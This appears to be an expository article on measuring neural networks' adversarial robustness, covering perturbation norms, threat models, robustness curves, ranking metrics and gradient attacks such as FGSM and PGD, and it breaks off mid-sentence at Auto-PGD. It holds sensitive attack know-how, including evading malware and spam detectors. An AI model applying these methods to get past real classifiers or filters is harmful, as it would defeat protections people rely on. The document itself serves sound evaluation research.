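# Measuring a neural network's adversarial robustness and comparing attacks against it

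## Adversarial examples and what an attack can prove

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Most methods were developed for image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The same ideas apply to spam filters, malware detectors and language models.

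Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Evaluators therefore run attacks, which search for failures directly. But a failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because an attack can fail even when the model has adversarial examples close to every input.

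### The classifier, its loss and its input gradient

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during training on labelled examples and then stay fixed. Its input is an image, represented as a vector $x$ of $d$ pixel values, each scaled to between 0 and 1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest one. The logits are written $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities.

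A loss function $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the network's output for input $x$ fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The resulting input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes this gradient in a single backward pass.

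### Measuring the size of a change

Write the altered input as $x' = x + \delta$. It is an adversarial example for the correct label $y$ if the largest logit at $x'$ belongs to some other class, if every entry of $x'$ still lies between 0 and 1, and if the change $\delta$ is no larger than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. "Larger" needs a unit, and researchers commonly use one of four norms:

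- ℓ0 counts the entries that differ. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once, whichever of its three colour values has changed.) Strictly this is no norm, since doubling a change does not double the count.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
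- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so a budget in ℓ∞ lets every pixel move a little.

Papers report ε on different scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 8 for colour images, meaning 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner add that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. The definition also relies on the experimenter's assumption that a change within the budget leaves the picture's true class the same, and nothing in the mathematics verifies this.

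Two quantities follow. The minimal distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

An input that the model already gets wrong has distance 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of $N$ test inputs whose minimal distance exceeds the budget:

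$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, d^*(x_i) > \varepsilon \,\right].$$

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals plain accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows. The threat model specifies the norm, the budget, and what the attacker may know.

### The first papers

Before 2013, work on evading a trained classifier dealt with linear models and a few closely related ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2013 and posted online four years later, extended this work to any classifier with a usable gradient. Its main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords, up to a fixed number, but not remove them, and used gradient descent to lower the detector's score.

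In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and posed the minimal-distance problem for deep image classifiers. They could not solve it exactly, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to balance the size of the change against the loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a person could not tell some of the altered pictures from the originals.

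In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that also applies to linear models. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ over $n$ inputs, and move every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score rises by about 3, although no single input has changed noticeably. They tested this on a logistic regression classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which still leaves the digits legible. For deep networks, they proposed the same step with the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input in place of the weights, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, and called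 it the fast gradient sign method.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the minimal distance has a formula, and a small example shows where it comes from. Let the score be $s(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + 1$, with one class where the score is positive and the other where it is negative. At the point (1, 0.5), the score is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. To bring it down to zero, the attacker has to find the smallest $\delta$ with $3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2 = -2$.

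The ℓ1 norm measures the total change across inputs, so the attacker should change only the input with the largest weight. Raising $x_2$ by 0.5 lowers the score by 2, which is enough. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any input, so the attacker should change both inputs by the same amount. Changing each by one unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so changing each by 2/7 is enough. Under ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. The weight vector has length 5, so the distance is 2/5.

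| Norm on the change | Divisor | Distance | Smallest change | Boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight, 4 | 0.5 | (0, +0.5) | (1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the weights, 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, +0.32) | (0.76, 0.82) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights, 7 | about 0.286 | (−0.286, +0.286) | (0.714, 0.786) |

These are distances to the boundary, and crossing it takes a hair more. (In ℓ0 the distance is 1, since lowering $x_1$ alone to just under 1/3 changes the class.)

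The pattern in the table is the dual-norm formula. For a linear score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and any $p$ from 1 to infinity,

$$d_p(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

so that ℓ1 pairs with ℓ∞, and ℓ2 with itself. The proof takes one line, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, point out. Hölder's inequality gives $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, and reaching the boundary requires $|w \cdot \delta| = |s(x)|$, so no successful change can be smaller than $|s(x)| / \|w\|_q$. A change of exactly that size does exist. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states it in full, after a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. For $1 < p < \infty$ each entry of the change is proportional to $|w_i|^{q-1}$, with the sign that moves the score toward zero. The formula takes no account of the limits on pixel values, which can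 push the true distance up.

Robustness in one norm does not determine robustness in another, even in this example. A second classifier with score $5x_1 - 3$ also gives 2 at (1, 0.5), and its boundary is 0.4 away in all three norms in the table. It is as robust as the first classifier in ℓ2, more robust in ℓ∞ and less robust in ℓ1.

### Why a deep network has no such formula

With several classes and linear logits, the region that receives one label is a polyhedron. The minimal distance is the distance to its nearest face, and the same formula applies to each face. A deep network has many nonlinear layers, so the region is generally not a polyhedron. The slope of the logits changes with the input, so the gradient at $x$ describes the boundary well only if the logits stay nearly linear between $x$ and the boundary.

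Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, show that the gradient at the boundary point nearest to $x$ would take the place of the weight vector. But anyone who knew that point would already know the minimal distance. Finding it means searching over thousands of dimensions, where descent can end in a local minimum that is not the global one. Carlini and colleagues say that the worst case is often computable in principle but usually intractable in practice.

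A network can withstand large random noise and still fail under a much smaller adversarial change, so testing with random noise can't replace the search for such a change. Franceschi and colleagues find that where the decision boundary is roughly flat, as it tends to be near the inputs of image classifiers, noise in a random direction must be longer in ℓ2 than the smallest adversarial change by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$ to change the prediction, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

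### What success and failure establish

A successful attack is a proof. It produces a particular $x'$, and anyone can run the model on it, read off the label and measure the distance from $x$. The claim that an input is robust is of another kind, since it covers every change within the budget, and an attack examines only a few of them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason: the defender has to show that no attack works. When an attack fails, all that follows with certainty is that this algorithm, with these settings and this starting point, did not find an adversarial example. (Some methods do prove that none exists, for certain networks and small budgets.)

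In symbols, let $d_a(x)$ be the size of the smallest successful change that attack $a$ finds, or infinity if it finds none. Then

$$d_a(x) \ge d^*(x) \quad \text{for every input, and so} \quad \rho_a(\varepsilon) \ge \rho^*(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every budget.}$$

Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, and better attacks can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues tested a network that labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. At ε = 8, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under an attack that took 7 smaller gradient steps, and 45.8% when that attack took 20. Its robust accuracy on those images at this ε is therefore at most 45.8%, but the experiment doesn't give a lower bound.

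The gap can be far wider. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average minimal distance of a small digit classifier as a fraction of the length of the image. Their own attack gave 0.20, the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues 0.25, and the fast gradient sign method 1.0. The last figure is partly due to the set-up, because they used one step size for all images and chose it so that 90% of them were misclassified. Still, an evaluator who had only the fast gradient sign result would have thought the network five times as robust as it could be according to the 0.20 estimate.

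In other cases a weak attack made a defence look sound. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, which found adversarial examples for 100% of the images, and concluded that distillation added little security. The same problem had appeared earlier in the PDF experiments. Biggio and colleagues found that linear detectors failed after 5 to 10 added keywords while neural networks looked "much more robust", but they traced the difference to their own method. The network's score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Once they added a term that drew the search toward typical legitimate files, the networks missed far more of the malware.

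Sometimes you can tell from simple arithmetic that an attack was too weak. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 but tested only with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes it would be right 10% of the time.

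At ordinary budgets no such shortcut exists, and a low success rate is equally consistent with a strong model and a weak attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers, because its output doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Failed attacks can still be evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluator tried and whether the attacks suited the model.

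### Measuring a model and ranking attacks

Someone measuring a model's robustness should run the best available attacks and, for each input, keep the smallest successful change that any of them found. Including a weak attack takes extra computing time but does not make the estimate worse.

To rank attacks, rather than measure robustness, researchers fix the model, the inputs, the norm and the amount of computation, and vary only the attack. They don't need to know the true minimal distance. If one attack fools the model on an image with a change of 0.3 and another needs 0.5, the first did better on that image. But the result may not carry over to another model. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest everywhere, because each relies on assumptions that don't hold for every model.

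Using a result from comparing attacks to measure robustness, or the reverse, can mislead. If one attack succeeds on 90% of inputs to model A and another on 60% of inputs to model B, we can't rank either the attacks or the models. Running the same attack on both models doesn't reliably rank them either, because it gives only an upper bound on each model's robust accuracy, and one bound may be looser than the other. Suppose the attack leaves A with 50% accuracy and B with 46%. If A's gradients mislead the attack, the true figures could be 20% and 45%.

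## Choosing the threat model and the measure to report

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, which changes they may make and what resources they may use. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Anyone who challenges the claim must also keep to the threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example that stays within some ℓ∞ limit but exceeds 1.5 in ℓ2 is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

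### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. In some applications, errors matter mainly in one direction. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about an attacker getting a harmless program flagged.

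Evaluators also have to decide how to count inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give two definitions. One counts such an input as a failure from the start. The other counts any input as a failure only once its prediction changes, so even a very inaccurate model starts with no failures. Papers also differ on which images they count when they report an attack's success rate. If a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 48 after it, the model fails on 52% of all images, but the attack succeeded on 32 of the 80 images that the model had labeled correctly, or 40%.

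A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and how the defence works, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except a small secret. The secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one with the same permitted changes, but the reverse doesn't hold.

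White-box tests can underestimate a deployed system's robustness. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of a social network that bans users the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture. Few attackers would get enough tries to learn much about its filter. They also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the defender moves first, as most papers seem to assume, the model has to withstand any method invented later.

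### The customary budgets

For images, the permitted changes are usually all those within a budget ε in one norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Scionis and colleagues use the same three values and add reference budgets for the remaining cases:

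| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 | 40 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 |

These budgets allow quite different changes to an image. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve of the 3,072 pixel values from 0 to 1, or change all of them by about 1/255 each. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2.3/255.

Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier papers and say that the true label should stay the same under every allowed change. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no stated reasons for the usual values and looked for a reference point in the data by measuring how far apart images of different classes lie. In ℓ∞, the closest such pair in a sample of 10,000 was 0.27 apart for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for handwritten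 digits and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs.

Full robustness is impossible once the attacker's budget reaches half of that distance, because the attacker can then move two images with different labels to the same midpoint, where no classifier can label both correctly. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 0.135, far above the customary 8/255 (0.031). For the traffic signs it is 0.035, so 8/255 is only just below it, and a budget of 0.3, which is common for handwritten digits, would make full robustness impossible.

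A perturbation budget can be small enough to keep the correct labels unchanged and still be unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 in ℓ∞ too strong because simple detectors recognised AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. It also reports that gradient-based attacks became even easier to detect at higher resolutions. But AutoAttack doesn't try to evade a detector, as an attacker who knew about one would. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke many published detection methods.

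### Do norm balls describe real attackers?

The set of all inputs within ε of an image is a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a random image from the data and may move it anywhere within such a ball. They object that no real attacker they could think of works under these rules, and sort attackers by what they may submit:

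- An indistinguishable change leaves the given image looking exactly the same to a person.
- A content-preserving change may be obvious. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video, since the viewers don't mind.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks or sounds real, such as an advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant.
- A content-constrained input has to carry a payload. Spammers compose their images from scratch and need only get the advertisement across.
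- An unconstrained input can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing example of an attacker who needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. In the best-known scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

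Norms also poorly reflect how people see changes to an image. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest ℓ∞ defence then known for handwritten digits, a network by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had broken at its budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, but by any amount. The digits stayed legible, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This attack needed no access to the network's parameters and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

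They also describe what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the next image wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on unaltered images, which makes the defended models more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage of the paper. He argues that errors an attacker can easily find and repeat at will matter more for security than the total number of errors, so the right balance depends on how often an attacker is present. He cites an earlier experiment in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

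Defenders of norm balls concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues agree that the threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a model without robustness to small ℓp changes almost certainly lacks robustness in more realistic settings too. Croce and colleagues call such robustness necessary but not sufficient. The argument is sound for any attacker who can make every change in the ball and more, such as someone who uploads image files. It is weaker for an attacker who can put a bag over a stop sign but can't adjust single pixels. Norm balls are also practical because a computer can check exactly whether an input is inside one, whereas nobody has a formula for "the content is still recognisable". Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the ℓp problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to others, but that the best solutions so far don't seem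 to.

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is a well-defined property of a network. A low value is a warning, but a high one doesn't show that a deployed system is safe, and Croce and colleagues say this about their own ranking. Evaluators should also report accuracy on unaltered images, because a defence can reduce it to gain robustness.

### How much computing to allow

When the aim is to measure a model's robustness, the threat model shouldn't limit the attacker's computation. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as the best attack requires. Almost any real attacker who can compute 100 gradient steps can also compute 1,000. If a model survives only because the attack stopped at step 100, its robust accuracy depends on how long the evaluator ran the attack.

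In practice, evaluators have to stop an attack after some number of steps. To test whether that number is high enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling it and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries, and in one case evaluators needed a million gradient steps. Unlike the evaluator's choice of when to stop, a limit on queries to someone else's system describes the attacker's access, as in the example of the social network, and can belong in the threat model.

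To compare attacks, researchers have to cap them all at the same amount of computation. Mądry and colleagues' attack did more damage with 20 steps than with 7. If two people had published those versions under different names, the 20-step version would have looked like a better method. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that papers introducing new attacks routinely allowed different amounts of computation. Capping the number of steps doesn't solve this, since some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings within a step. *AttackBench* therefore counts every forward and backward pass through the model, stops each attack at the same total, and keeps the best adversarial example found by then.

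### Single figures, curves and areas

After running the attacks, the evaluator has one distance for each image, $d_1, \dots, d_N$, and can summarise these distances in several ways.

Robust accuracy at a single budget ε doesn't distinguish an image that fails just past ε from one that withstands 10ε. The median distance is the budget at which half the images have failed, but it doesn't measure how fragile the weaker half is. The mean distance uses every image, but a few very robust images can keep it high even when many are fragile. If the attack finds no adversarial example for some image, that image's distance is infinite, and so is the mean.

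The robustness curve, $\rho(\varepsilon)$, plots robust accuracy at every budget $\varepsilon$. One run of an attack that looks for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve, since the evaluator only has to sort the distances. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new budget. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, because an attack with no limit on its changes must eventually succeed. The curve preserves the list of distances but not which image each one belongs to, so two models with identical curves may fail on different images.

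The area under the curve brings the evaluator back to a single number. Each image adds a strip of height $1/N$ and length $d_i$, so the area under the whole curve is the mean distance:

$$\int_0^{\infty} \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i .$$

If the evaluator stops at some limit $\varepsilon_0$, the area is the mean of the distances, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. The area doesn't show whether the robustness lies at small budgets or large ones. Cinà and colleagues add that areas are not directly comparable between models that differ in accuracy on unaltered images, because the more accurate model's curve starts higher.

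A small example shows how much the choice matters. On five images, model M has distances of 1, 2, 9, 10 and 12, and model N has 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, all in units of 1/255.

| Measure | M | N | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 60% | 100% | N |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | 60% | 0% | M |
| Median distance | 9 | 6 | M |
| Mean distance, or area under the whole curve | 6.8 | 5.8 | M |
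| Area up to ε = 8 | 5.4 | 5.8 | N |

N is ahead from ε = 1 until just below 5, the two are tied from 5 until just below 6, and M is ahead from 6 until its last image fails at 12. All five rows are correct. If the attacker can realistically change pixels by up to 4 steps, N is the better model, and M's greater robustness on three images at larger budgets is irrelevant.

### When curves cross

Göpfert and colleagues proposed robustness curves because any single figure depends on two rather arbitrary choices, the budget and the norm. Their curves plot the share of failures, so they rise with the budget. For a linear classifier the norm hardly matters, because by the dual-norm formula switching norms multiplies all distances to the decision boundary by the same constant, which stretches the curve but keeps its shape. With a curved decision boundary, the shape can change too. In their example,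 every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the points all fail at the same ℓ2 budget but at different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets.

Robustness in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in every other ℓp norm at the same numerical budget, because a perturbation's ℓp norm is never smaller than its largest change to any single input value. This guarantee is weak at the customary budgets. A model that withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 must also withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.031, but the customary ℓ2 budget is sixteen times as large.

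Risse and colleagues checked whether curves cross for trained networks as well. They attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and different training methods. One of these methods is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. Converted from their error rates, the robust accuracies in ℓ∞ are:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
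|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first among the four robust methods at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 use budgets throughout this range.

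Testing at a few budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate finite sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second. The construction is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee about the budgets between those tested. Of the 22 robustness papers they counted at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

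A fixed budget can also influence training. Risse and colleagues examined several networks, two of which had been trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, one on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing. The curves for both changed slope at about 0.1, which the researchers took as a possible sign that training had moved the decision boundary just beyond that size. A network with such a boundary scores well at 0.1 but may do little better than an ordinary network at 0.12.

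### Ranking 30 defended models

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested ranking stability on a larger scale. They ranked 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, by AutoAttack's results at ten budgets, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable because rankings at very small budgets mostly reflect ordinary accuracy. But some models also change order at budgets above the usual one, and the paper shows one such pair under each norm.

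The differences between norms are larger still. The table gives the places of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in separate rankings for each norm, based on whole curves:

| Norm used in training | Place in ℓ0 | Place in ℓ1 | Place in ℓ2 | Place in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Training against one norm often added little robustness under the others, and even the model trained on three norms ranked only 15th under ℓ∞. The rankings agreed more closely on ImageNet, where the same five models were in the top half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. A claim that one model is the most robust is therefore meaningful only if it names the norm.

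To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. For each image $x$, they take the largest distance that any model $g$ in the pool $\mathcal{M}$ achieves, where each $d_g(x)$ is the smallest successful change that their attacks found against $g$. These values define an imaginary best defence, the defence frontier, with its own curve $\rho_{\text{def}}$. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier's:

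$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}, \qquad d_{\text{def}}(x) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{M}} d_g(x),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index lies between 0 and 1.

No model in the pool has a distance above $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$, so every curve reaches zero by that point and each area is a mean distance. For M and N, with the images in the order given, the frontier's distances are 5, 5, 9, 10 and 12, with a mean of 8.2. M scores 6.8/8.2, or 0.83, and N scores 5.8/8.2, or 0.71. Adding a third model with distances 20, 1, 1, 1 and 1 raises the frontier's mean to 11.2 and lowers M's score to 0.61, although M hasn't changed. A new model rescales the other scores but can't change their order, which is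 always the order of the models' mean distances.

Scores from different pools are therefore not comparable, so Scionis and colleagues released a fixed reference pool. The scores also depend on the attacks. When they raised the query limit from 4,000 to 12,000, the order of the models hardly changed, but one model's ℓ0 score rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. More queries can only shorten distances, so the frontier must have fallen more than that model's own curve.

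The index gives every budget up to $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ the same weight, so nobody has to choose one, but some of those budgets may be too large for a realistic attacker. M beats N on the index because of images that fail at budgets of 9, 10 and 12. Anyone with a particular attacker in mind should compare the curves at the budgets available to that attacker. If one curve lies below the other throughout, the models rank the same at every budget. When the lower curve belongs to a candidate model, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting that model early, because further attacks can only lower its curve. This assumes that further attacks wouldn't lower the reference model's curve by as much.

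### Sampling error

Robust accuracy on a test set is also an estimate of robust accuracy on new images of the same kind. If an attack leaves a share $\hat{\rho}$ of $n$ independently drawn images correctly classified, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\rho} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\rho}\,(1-\hat{\rho})}{n}} .$$

At 60% robust accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points for 1,000 images, ±1.4 for the 5,000 ImageNet images in RobustBench and ±1 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. In the study by Scionis and colleagues, the ImageNet model with the highest robust accuracy at 4/255 led by 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000, and ranked fourth on the Defense Optimality Index. When two models are tested on the same images, a paired test can detect smaller differences than these intervals suggest.

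Attacks are also partly random, but this usually matters much less than the sampling of images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.02 points. For a CIFAR-10 model with 62.8% robust accuracy, the standard error from sampling images is about thirty times as large as the variation between seeds.

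Neither figure covers the error from a weak attack, which can be larger than both. Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered Mądry and colleagues' measured accuracy by 4.2 points, about four times the margin for 10,000 images.

If an attack never succeeds, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. Suppose the attack would succeed on a share $r$ of all such images. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. An attack that fails on all 100 test images could still succeed on up to about 3% of new ones, and after 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3%. The trials have to be independent, so ten runs on the same image don't count as ten trials. Success rates over repeated attempts need a separate calculation.

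## How gradient attacks search for adversarial examples

White-box attacks on image classifiers use the input gradient to solve one of two optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack looks for the change that raises the loss most within a given ε:

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

A smallest-change (minimum-norm) attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model misclassify the image, so it estimates the minimal distance directly.

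The fixed-budget problem is easier than the smallest-change problem, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. The fixed-budget constraints apply only to δ, so an attack can take any step and then move the result back to the nearest permitted point. In the smallest-change problem, the constraint applies to the model's prediction, and no simple operation moves an image to the nearest misclassified one.

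A fixed-budget attack suits a threat model with a single ε, while a smallest-change attack suits an evaluation of the whole robustness curve. An evaluator can also use a fixed-budget attack to estimate distances by running it at several budgets and narrowing the range for each image.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change of the same ℓ∞ size would raise the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient changes over the course of the step, but FGSM computes it only once. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest changes.

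Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues ran with 7 and 20 steps, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under ℓ∞ the update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $P$ is the projection back into the permitted set. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss.) The projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. On the scale from 0 to 255, let ε be 8 and α be 2. A pixel value that started at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. Under ℓ2, the attack follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

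PGD can start at the original image or at a random point within the budget. The loss may have many local maxima, and different starting points can lead to different ones. Evaluators therefore often run the attack from several starting points and count it as successful on an image if any run succeeds.

### Auto-PGD

PGD's results depend heavily on the step size α. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss tended to level off below the value that their method, Auto-PGD, reached.

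Auto-PGD chooses the step size as it runs:

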